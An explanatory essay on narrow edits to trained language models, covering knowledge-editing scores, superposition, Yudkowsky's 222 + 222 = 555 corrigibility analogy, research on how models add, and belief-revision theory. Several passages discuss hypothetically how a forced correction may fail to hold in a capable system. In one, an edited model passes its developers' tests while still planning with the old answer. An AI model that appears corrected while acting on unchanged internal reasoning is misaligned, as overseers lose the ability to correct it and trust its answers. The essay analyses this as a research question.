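# Whether one learned concept in a capable AI model can be overridden without broad side effects

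## What is a narrow edit, and what counts as a side effect?

A narrow edit is a change to a trained AI model that aims to alter one fact, concept or behaviour and nothing else. Developers may want one when a fact changes, such as who leads a country's government, when a model has picked up an error from its training text, or when it has learned something they would rather remove. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to change a finished model in one place. Researchers disagree about how far this can work. A large model stores what it has learned in overlapping form, so a change aimed at one item may miss the underlying concept or disturb much else. This matters for AI safety because correcting a flaw in an advanced system after training would often require a narrow edit.

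Suppose someone wants a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, to name Lyon as the capital of France. Researchers like to use false facts for such tests because the model is unlikely to give the new answer already. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, in which the French capital moves to London. If the edited model answers "Lyon" when a user asks for the capital of France, the edit has succeeded in some sense, but that answer doesn't show what else has changed. If the model still says the French capital is on the Seine, the edit has changed little more than one reply. If the model now names Lyon as the capital of Italy too, the edit has damaged an unrelated fact. For some questions, such as where the French parliament sits, it isn't obvious which answer the person requesting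 the edit should want.

### What there is to edit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token. After "The capital of France is", the model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

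The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply their inputs by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model used in many editing experiments, has about eight billion of them. The internal activity consists of the vectors, which the model computes afresh for each text. A lasting edit has to change the weights or add something alongside them, because a change to the activity lasts only for that run.

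No single weight holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that in language models even one neuron, a single unit in an MLP layer, typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions. One proposed reason is superposition. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that stands for a recognisable property. If a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, they cannot all lie at right angles, so some of them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how small trained networks tolerate this overlap. The features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, and a nonlinear step suppresses the slight interference between them. Changing the weights along one feature's direction would then also affect the features that overlap with it, which is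 a large part of the intuition behind pessimism about narrow edits. This is still only an intuition. Neurons also look mixed when features lie at right angles but are rotated away from the neurons' axes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring superposition from mixed neurons alone.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. For the Lyon edit, the training program computes a loss,

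L = −log p(Lyon | "The capital of France is"),

shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. If the probability p starts at 0.001, L is about 6.9; at p = 0.9 it is about 0.1. L depends on one prompt and one answer, so nothing in it protects the answer about Italy. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, point to a further trouble: L keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training goes on pushing after the edit has already succeeded.

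Developers often fine-tune a model through a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. A layer that multiplied its input by a matrix W now multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. An adapter this small can still have broad effects, because BA has the same dimensions as W and the layer applies W + BA to every text it processes.

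### Changing an output, changing a concept

Here, a concept means an internal representation that the model uses across many contexts, whereas an output is one reply to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the model's internal features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead. Texas was an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

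A later experiment shows the sharing more directly. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this swap could have changed at most one of the four answers.

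The France example worked better than most. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The model's top answer fit the new concept in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Another test replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a representation can serve many purposes, but changing it may not affect every use of the same knowledge.

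The Lyon request fits neither description well. Tying the word "Lyon" to one prompt would change only an output, while swapping the whole concept of Paris for that of Lyon would also move the Eiffel Tower to Lyon. The request seems to require changing only the link from France to its capital and leaving both cities otherwise alone. The swaps above do not settle whether that is possible, because they changed the model's activity during a run, not its weights.

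### Ways to intervene

The easiest way to make the model answer "Lyon" is to put an instruction in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" in front of the new fact, and the effect lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context. Knowledge editing replaces a particular fact, usually by changing selected weights directly. The changes are either calculated or predicted by a second network trained to do so. Fine-tuning can change the same weights by training on examples. Unlearning tries to remove something without putting a new answer in its place. The developer supplies a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples on which it should stay unchanged. An external memory leaves the model as it was. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stores edits and uses a small classifier to estimate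 whether a new question falls under one of them. If the estimate is at least 0.5, a second model answers using the stored edit; otherwise the original model answers. Prompts and external memories are not narrow edits in the strict sense, because they don't change the trained model, but they are a useful comparison for methods that do.

### Four scores

Editing research relies on four scores. The formulas here follow *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), with simpler notation. Let f₀ be the model before the edit and f₁ the model after it. Let f(x) be a model's top answer to question x, and let y be the right answer after the edit, if there is one. The expression 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the set of edited questions, N(E) their paraphrases, O(E) a set of unrelated questions, and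 D(E) a set of questions whose answers follow from the new fact.

| Score | In words | In symbols | Lyon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of edited questions that get the new answer | mean over E of 1{f₁(x) = y} | "What is the capital of France?" Lyon |
| Generalisation | Share of paraphrases that get the new answer | mean over N(E) of 1{f₁(x) = y} | "Which city is France's capital?" Lyon |
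| Locality | Share of unrelated questions whose answer stays as it was | mean over O(E) of 1{f₁(x) = f₀(x)} | "What is the capital of Italy?" Same answer as before |
| Portability | Share of follow-on questions that get the answer the new fact implies | mean over D(E) of 1{f₁(x) = y} | "Which river flows through the capital of France?" The Rhône or the Saône |

The locality formula compares the edited model's answers with its answers before the edit, not with the correct answers. If the model used to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and an unrelated edit accidentally corrects this, the correction counts against the edit.

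Portability is the most demanding of the four, and many studies leave it out. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists two common kinds of test. One reverses the relation by asking which country has Lyon as its capital. The other asks for something that follows from the new answer, such as the president's party after an edit changes the president of the United States. Early methods did far worse on portability than on paraphrases. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recounts a 2023 comparison that found about 50% portability against 90% generalisation. Those figures are for the methods and models of that year, but they show how much a test made only of paraphrases can miss.

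### Spreading far enough and no further

An unedited model has perfect locality. Jeong and colleagues list the unedited Llama 3 8B at 100 for locality and 0.87 for reliability. A model that replied "Lyon" to everything would be perfectly reliable but have almost no locality. Actual methods fall between these extremes, and a single setting often determines where. The method in *SAKE* (2025) intervenes on the model's activity when a new question is close enough to an edited one. Broadening the definition of "close enough" applies the edit to more paraphrases, but also to more questions it should not affect.

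Jeong and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for changes to the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,000 false facts from CounterFact, a standard set of such edits, and stopped raising the probability of each new answer once it reached a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to nearly 1 increased generalisation from 47.37 to 62.35 and cut locality from 44.75 to 19.48. The generalisation score covers only paraphrases, and the drop in locality comes from thousands of edits together, so these results don't measure the side effects of a single edit. Still, portability requires an edit to affect more than paraphrases, so it would be surprising if improving it reduced locality less.

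The definitions don't force this trade-off, because the unrelated questions and the follow-on questions are separate sets, and an ideal edit would score 100 on both. Better training also helps. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, Jeong and colleagues beat the two closest fine-tuning methods on both generalisation and locality. Doing well on both is hard because the two kinds of question can be very similar. In one test from *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), the model's answer about what type of music Hamid Drake plays has to stay the same, while its answer about the country where that genre arose has to change. Similarly, if an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but its answer to whether the tower stands in the French capital should change from yes to no.

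Somebody also has to decide which questions an edit should affect and which it should not. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "editing scope" for the inputs that an edit should affect, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". They trained their editor on examples of what should and should not change, so whoever picks the examples decides the scope. Cohen and colleagues expect that editing a model's answer about the capital of France will not change its answer about the population of Poland, but they admit that it is unclear how to sort facts in general automatically.

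Logic alone doesn't settle whether an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France should also move the parliament there. A country's government can sit outside its capital. The Dutch capital is Amsterdam, but the government sits in The Hague. A person who asks for the edit might mean that Lyon now has the legal title, that the government moved there last year, or that, in an alternative history, Paris was never the capital. The same training sentence could be used for all three. If the edited model then places the parliament in Lyon, that is an intended result under the second meaning but a side effect under the first.

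A side effect is an unintended change that the edit does not logically require, so "no side effects" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the intended change. "Ripple effect" is a broader term. Cohen and colleagues coined it for changes that an edit implies, but Ren and colleagues also use it for unwanted disturbance, so it is best understood as any change in related knowledge, wanted or not.

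### Superficial, coherent, damaging

Once we have decided which answers should change, an edit can be superficial, coherent or damaging. It is superficial if the model names Lyon when asked directly for the capital of France but otherwise answers as though the capital were still Paris. It is coherent if the model's answers about the capital's river and region, and its answer to the reversed question, also change to match, while its answers about Rome stay the same. It is damaging if unrelated answers change, or if the model gets worse at something like arithmetic.

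An edit can be both superficial and damaging. In the CounterFact experiment, an earlier fine-tuning method without the safeguards of Jeong and colleagues scored 99.77 for reliability, but only 55.83 for generalisation and 1.87 for locality. The new answers often failed to carry over to rephrased questions, and almost none of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

Low portability is also ambiguous on its own. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong replies that an edited LLaMA model, a 2023 predecessor of Llama 3, gave to follow-on questions. In 20.5% of cases the model gave the old answer, as expected after a superficial edit. In 45% it declined to answer, with text such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong object or unrelated text. So in most of these failures, the model's answers about related things had become worse, which a portability score alone would not distinguish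 from no change.

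## Why might one forced exception fail to stay isolated?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, makes a well-known argument that narrow edits cannot hold in a capable system. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system that has trained on so many arithmetic problems that its machinery reflects "the common coherent core of arithmetic". Its developers then try to make it say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He concedes that this might work on problems like the ones in the training set, but he thinks it is "incredibly likely to break" on new problems far from those. He uses the sum as an analogy for corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its developers correct, retrain or shut it down.

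### The premises

The passage is short and leaves some steps unstated. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Training on enough arithmetic gives a system general machinery for adding, and not just a list of remembered sums.
2. That machinery already produces 444 for 222 + 222, so the exception has to overrule it. Teaching the system something it had no view on would be easier.
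3. Training enforces the exception only on problems that resemble the training examples.
4. A system capable enough to worry about also solves problems very unlike its training examples, and it uses the general machinery to do so.

On unfamiliar problems, then, the machinery is running and nothing enforces the exception.

This conclusion is only about the exception. Yudkowsky expects something like a superficial edit, where the system answers 555 to familiar questions and reverts to 444 elsewhere. He does not say that the system would forget how to add. The worry that one false sum would ruin all the others needs a separate argument.

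### From one false sum to 0 = 1

Suppose a system accepts that 222 + 222 = 555, still holds that 222 + 222 = 444, and applies the ordinary rules to both. Then:

- 444 = 555, because both equal 222 + 222.
- 0 = 111, subtracting 444 from each side.
- 0 = 1, dividing each side by 111.

Multiplying the last line by any number n gives 0 = n. All numbers are therefore equal, so the system could "prove" that 7 × 8 is 56, 3, or any other number.

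Without the division by 111, the exception has more limited effects. If the system only adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers, 0 = 111 makes the numbers wrap around every 111, like hours on a clock. Since 222, 444 and 555 are all multiples of 111, they become equal, so 222 + 222 = 555 is true. No contradiction follows as long as the system also drops the rule that 0 and 111 are different numbers. 1 and 112 then become the same number, though 3 and 4 remain different.

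Another option is to keep the ordinary numbers and change what "+" means. We can define an operation that matches addition for every pair of numbers except 222 and 222, for which it gives 555. This operation is consistent, but the result now depends on how a sum is grouped. For example, (222 + 222) + 1 is 556, while 222 + (222 + 1) is 445. That makes it unusable for counting stock, so a system that has to do so would need ordinary addition as well, perhaps under another name, or it could get the true total by working out 221 + 223.

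The collapse to 0 = 1 also requires a reasoner that draws the consequences. People hold contradictory beliefs for years without concluding that all numbers are equal, because they rarely consider the two beliefs together. A calculator program with the extra line "if both inputs are 222, return 555" would keep running without trouble. Intel's early Pentium processors had similar exceptions by accident. They got certain divisions slightly wrong because an internal table lacked a few entries, but they still did other calculations correctly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely found the fault in 1994 only by comparing results that should have matched.

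### What would push the exception out

Readers discussing the essay gave a more mechanical explanation. A system that learns from evidence can put 222 crates next to 222 crates, count them, and get 444. Whatever process corrects its other mistakes will then correct the forced exception too, unless the developers shield the exception from that process and protect the shield from correction as well. *AGI Ruin* uses the phrase "reality hits back" to make the same point about false beliefs in general.

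Even if the system never counts any crates, looking for general patterns will lead it to find that 2 + 2 = 4, 111 + 111 = 222, and four 111s make 444. Checking these results against each other exposes the forced exception.

The last possibility is that the system passes all its developers' tests and its own checks, but the edit doesn't make the change the developers wanted. The system could treat "What is 222 + 222?" as a question with a customary reply, answering 555 but still using 444 when it plans.

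Current language models only partly fit this account. Evidence can sway a model's answers within a conversation, but it can change the model's weights only through further training. Evidence also puts pressure on beliefs more clearly than on goals. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality does not correct a system's goals in this way, so his analogy needs some other source of pressure on goals.

### Three models that all answer 555

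Imagine three edited models, each of which answers 555 when asked for 222 + 222.

- The *stored exception* has a record for the pair 222 and 222, and uses it wherever that pair comes up, including halfway through a longer problem.
- The *altered rule* adds an extra 111 to every sum, and multiplies and subtracts to match.
- The *way of speaking* works out 444 and replaces it with 555 only in reply to the direct question.

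In the table's word problem, a depot receives 222 crates in the morning and 222 in the afternoon, and each lorry holds 100 crates. How many lorries does the depot need?

| Question | Unedited model | Stored exception | Altered rule | Way of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 + 222 | 444 | 555 | 555 | 555 |
| 221 + 223 | 444 | 444 | 555 | 444 |
| 2 × 222 | 444 | 444 | 555 | 444 |
| 555 − 222 | 333 | 333 | 222 | 333 |
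| Lorries | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Under the altered rule, 222 + 222 = 555, so 555 − 222 = 222. The rule also makes 1 + 1 equal 113, so this edit is badly damaging, and nearly any sum would reveal it.

The stored exception and the way of speaking are much harder to tell apart. They give the same answer to every sum in the table and differ only over the lorries, where the model needs the total but nobody asks for it. A test of only sums would not distinguish them, however many it included.

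The stored exception is the narrow edit the developers asked for, but it looks odd because 222 + 222 now equals 555 while 2 × 222 still equals 444. There is no principled way to decide whether a good edit should also have changed the multiplication, because no version of ordinary arithmetic differs in just this one sum. By contrast, we can describe a world in which Lyon is the capital of France and work out most of what else would be true there. Arithmetic is therefore close to the worst case for a narrow edit, and a failure there would not show that edits to ordinary facts must fail too.

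### How language models add

The argument's first premise is that training produces a coherent core of arithmetic. Researchers have looked inside several models to see how they add, and found something messier.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the network estimates the answer while another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from human-written text but had to find its own way of doing them. So a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it used, even when nobody has edited the model.

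Other work describes a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Each neuron makes some answers more likely, and the model produces the right answer because many neurons raise its likelihood. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem appears as symbols, Python code or a word problem. In three Llama-3 models, they found a compact group of neurons that all three formats share. When a model got a problem right in one format but wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none.

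This partly helps an editor, because these models share arithmetic neurons across formats, and changing those neurons could affect the problem about lorries as well as the bare sum. But the same neurons are used for many other sums. For symbolic addition in Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues classed 808 of the shared neurons as responding to digit patterns in the result, 596 as responding to its remainder, and none as responding to two identical operands. None of these categories looks specific to "222 plus itself", and neurons that favour 444 as a result presumably do so for 221 + 223 too. The study covers only neurons in the later layers, at the last position in the prompt, so a more specific mechanism could exist elsewhere.

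Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also found that models use similar circuits, or subnetworks, for sums written in numerals and in words. They tested five models on three-term expressions. The circuit that picks out which operation comes first in 6 + 2 × 5 did not seem to take part in the calculation. They suspect that the models rely on memory or heuristics rather than working through the expression in order.

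If a model did use the school method, we might expect something inside it to work like a carry. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for this in Olmo-3-7B. Simple classifiers could detect the carry from the model's activity. Dalton then swapped activity between problems with opposite carries, choosing cases where the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. Across 64 pairs of problems, one method produced the expected answer at most 12.5% of the time, and another never did. So although the carry could be detected, Dalton did not find a way to control it reliably. The model may spread the computation over many places, or the swaps may have targeted the wrong ones.

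There is also evidence that models use something more like a procedure. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding longer and longer numbers, and all of them did poorly as the length grew. In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or mishandled a borderline carry, where the digits in a column add up to 9 or 10. Together these made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They look like the mistakes a person makes when adding in columns. The carry errors roughly fit a fixed chance p of a mistake at each borderline carry, so the chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of getting 50 right is about 60%.

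A single model may also use more than one method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that Gemini Pro's errors on ordinary addition did not follow the formula that fitted two other models, but they did when the prompt made Gemini Pro split each number into digits and write out every step. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro chooses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also allows that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

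So the first premise seems about half right for these models. Their machinery for adding is general enough to work across formats and on new sums, but it does not look like one rule. The lack of a single rule weakens the case that an exception must conflict with the rest, because one more irregularity in a bag of heuristics contradicts nothing in particular. It also makes a clumsy edit more likely to affect other sums.

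### Small models that learned false sums

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, came close to testing the 555 example directly. They trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers. These about 2,000 forced exceptions included 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the right answer is 5485. The trained models gave nearly all the false answers and still added almost perfectly on sums they had not seen, judging by the first digit of each answer, the focus of the analysis.

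After about 4,000 training steps, the models gave the right answers to nearly all the corrupted problems, even though the training data never contained those answers. They had learned to add and applied the rule to the exceptions too. They started to give the false answers only after about 5,000 steps.

Even then, the right answers could be found inside the models. Du and colleagues checked which answer each layer's activity pointed to. On the corrupted problems, one intermediate layer pointed to the correct first digit about half the time and to the memorised one about a tenth of the time. By the final layer, the activity almost always pointed to the memorised digit. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the models almost always completed the sum correctly.

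They also traced how the takeover works. The models produced the false answers through small changes in the usual pattern of existing neurons, not through a simple look-up table from questions to answers. For 3536 + 4028, which the models had memorised as 6108, the activity of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its response to other sums kept the same broad shape but became noisier. When the researchers restored the neurons' activity from before the memorisation, the false answers weakened sharply and ordinary addition was barely affected.

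This is strong evidence that, at least in small networks, one false sum doesn't break the rest of arithmetic, since the models held about 2,000 of them. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2% and 10% false answers, though they expect addition to fail if the share is high enough.

It is less clear which of the three imagined models these networks resemble. They appear to compute something like the right sum and then overwrite it, as in the way of speaking. But the experiment didn't include a task like the lorry problem, which would require a model to use the overwritten sum in a later step. The result also doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he allowed that an exception might hold on problems like those in training, and all the test sums had the same four-digit form. These models also learned the exceptions alongside 38,000 correct sums, which kept the rule in place throughout, and someone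 editing a finished model may not have that protection.

Larger models can also carry traces of a right answer while giving a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied the ordinary mistakes of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on three-digit sums. Simple classifiers could recover the first digit of the correct answer from the model's internal activity more than 90% of the time, even though the model had got half of the test problems wrong. The researchers think the classifiers are probably cleaning up partial, noisy information about the result rather than reading off a finished answer that the model had computed but not given.

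### Does the pressure grow with the ability to reason?

Yudkowsky could reply that none of these models reasons well enough to test his claim. The claim covers only systems whose abilities extend far beyond their training. MIRI's edition of the essay adds that problems may come back at higher levels of intelligence "after being suppressed by a first patch". A four-layer network goes from question to answer in a single pass and never compares 222 + 222 with 2 × 222. A model that writes out its reasoning might well make that comparison, or it might split the sum into 200 + 200, 20 + 20 and 2 + 2, get 444, and have both that and the forced answer to compare. A model that can reach an answer in more ways, and checks more of them, has more chances to find the conflict.

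There is modest evidence that training can make a model's written working more useful. Dalton compared three successive training stages of the same Olmo model. All three versions answered correctly more often when given working written by the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than when given working from the earlier versions. But the final version's own gain from writing out its working, 6.2 percentage points, was not significantly larger than the earliest version's gain. Dalton did not plant a false sum, so the study does not show what a model does when its working conflicts with an exception.

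I would expect the pressure to grow with ability, but noticing a conflict does not decide how to resolve it.

A model that spots the contradiction could drop the exception, or it could keep 555 as a local convention and use ordinary addition for everything else. Better reasoners are better at keeping such conventions separate. A mathematician can work in arithmetic modulo 111 and still count change correctly. Developers already train models to behave differently under different conditions, and one experiment trained models on mathematics that depends on location.

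Consistency checks are unlikely to undo an exception that the model treats as a convention, because it no longer contradicts anything. But such an exception may be useless to the developers. If they wanted the model to plan as though there were 555 crates, a model that treats 555 as the customary reply will keep giving that reply and still send five lorries.

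## When one fact changes, what else ought to change?

An edit request names one new fact, and that fact alone often doesn't settle what else should change. Suppose somebody wants a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A planet in a circular orbit of radius r then has a year of length

T = 2πr² / √k,

where k is the strength of the Sun's pull. The new law doesn't give a value for k. If we choose k so that the Sun pulls on the Earth exactly as hard as it does now, our year keeps its 365 days, but Mars takes about 848 days to go round the Sun instead of 687. The same choice makes gravity at the Earth's surface many thousands of times stronger. If we keep our own weight the same instead, the Sun's pull becomes far too weak to hold the Earth in its orbit. Something familiar has to change, and the request doesn't say what.

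### Revising a set of beliefs

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone edited a neural network. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine described our beliefs as a connected fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we can revise them in many different ways. We can keep any belief if we change enough others, and no belief is immune to revision.

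Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives a small example. A database contains four statements:

1. All European swans are white.
2. The bird in the trap is a swan.
3. The bird in the trap comes from Sweden.
4. Sweden is part of Europe.

Together the statements imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. Dropping statement 1 makes the database consistent again, and the bird is then a black Swedish swan. Dropping statement 3 also restores consistency, in which case European swans are all white and this one came from somewhere else. Each revision gives up one statement, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either, but they lead to different expectations about the colour of the next Swedish swan. If statement 1 is dropped, the database could still contain the weaker claim that all European swans except this one are white, or only that all except some Swedish ones are.

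In 1985 Peter Gärdenfors, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. Its guiding idea is minimal change: accept the new sentence, stay consistent, and give up as little as possible. To revise a set of beliefs K by a sentence p, remove just enough for K to stop implying that p is false, then add p and everything that follows:

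K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

There can be several ways to remove "just enough", as with the swans. In AGM, a reasoner chooses between them by entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by usefulness, and gives up the lowest-ranked first. A law of nature usually ranks above a single observation. But the theory only constrains the form of the ranking, so two people who rank the same beliefs differently can both revise them correctly.

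Even the principle of changing as few beliefs as possible is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls recovery the most debated rule of the AGM theory of belief revision. Recovery requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores every belief lost in the removal. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells you that she did have a child. Under recovery, you would have to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though the source mentioned neither.

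One proposal that avoids recovery has something like a built-in side effect. Of any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without losing the other. This holds even for unrelated beliefs, such as a scholar's beliefs that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

### Does an edit define a change of belief?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing faces all of these problems. Researchers typically give an editing method a prompt and a new answer, then expect the rest of the model's knowledge to stay consistent with that answer. The paper lists twelve open problems about what an edit should do, how to test it, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

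Many edits don't settle which other facts should change. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, so a strange answer after an edit may follow reasonably from a strange belief it held before.

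Hase and colleagues would like to test editing on central beliefs because those are the hardest to change, but the consequences of changing them are also the hardest to work out. For example, if the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The researchers suggest that we might reasonably excuse any editing method from handling 2 + 2 = 5, which would presumably also excuse it from working out consequences such as 222 + 222 = 555.

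Edits to ordinary facts can also be hard to score. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but experts could disagree about how much. Most benchmarks also replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work found it easier to insert a falsehood than to correct a mistake.

The third group of problems concerns the model itself. A model that has learned from many authors may imitate many people without having one set of beliefs, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Predicting text from a fixed collection also gives a model little practice in revising beliefs, so there is no obvious reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to revise them rationally. However, Hase and colleagues mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved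 informative, an ability that editors might build on.

To get a case with a computable right answer, they built an artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, using facts from the public database Wikidata, and trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on them. In this world, where people studied affects which job they are likely to have. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which follows the rules of probability exactly, counts the same sentences and treats the edit as further evidence, for example as 1,000 more sentences stating the new fact. It then calculates the probability that person s has job j by adding up over every possible place of study u:

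P(j | s) = Σ P(j | u) × P(u | s).

As an invented example, suppose the reasoner is 95% sure that someone attended a university where 60% of students became politicians, and 5% sure that they attended one where 10% did. The probability that this person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. The reasoner's best guess about her job changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make that inference. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer like this, the model always gave the new fact when asked directly, but its second answer matched the reasoner's only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people barely changed.

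But the 1% figure depends on accepting this reasoner as the standard. Its formula predicts Coates's job only from where she studied, so it gives no special weight to sentences that state her job directly. Someone who had often read that she was a producer, and then learned that she had gone to a different university, could reasonably still believe that she was a producer, which would also be the smaller change. The model was also small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

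### Testing the consequences

RippleEdits, a benchmark from Cohen and colleagues, tests consequences that should follow for certain, not just probably. It contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Six kinds of question check what should change and what should stay the same. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last two columns show the accuracy of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the popular subjects after a weight edit with the ROME method and after a prompt that states the new fact.

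| Test | Example question | Desired answer | ROME (%) | Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
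| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. Popular subjects were harder on one measure, logical generalisation. After ROME edits to another model, GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on each edit to a popular subject.

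Even these questions don't always have one right answer. Cohen and colleagues also describe a rule that siblings share a mother. Applied literally to this edit, the rule would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too, but the last row of the table requires Prince's mother to stay the same. If the two are half-brothers with the same father, neither man's mother has to change.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of two to four steps. For example, if Rishi Sunak becomes the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The benchmark has 9,218 items with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones. When ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on the multi-step questions fell steeply. *MQuAKE* has its own faults, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that the field needs more reliable evaluations to make progress.

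*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) attributes such failures to edits that change shallow layers but leave deeper ones as they were. A model that retrieves the fact for the second step of a question from its deeper layers can still retrieve the old one.

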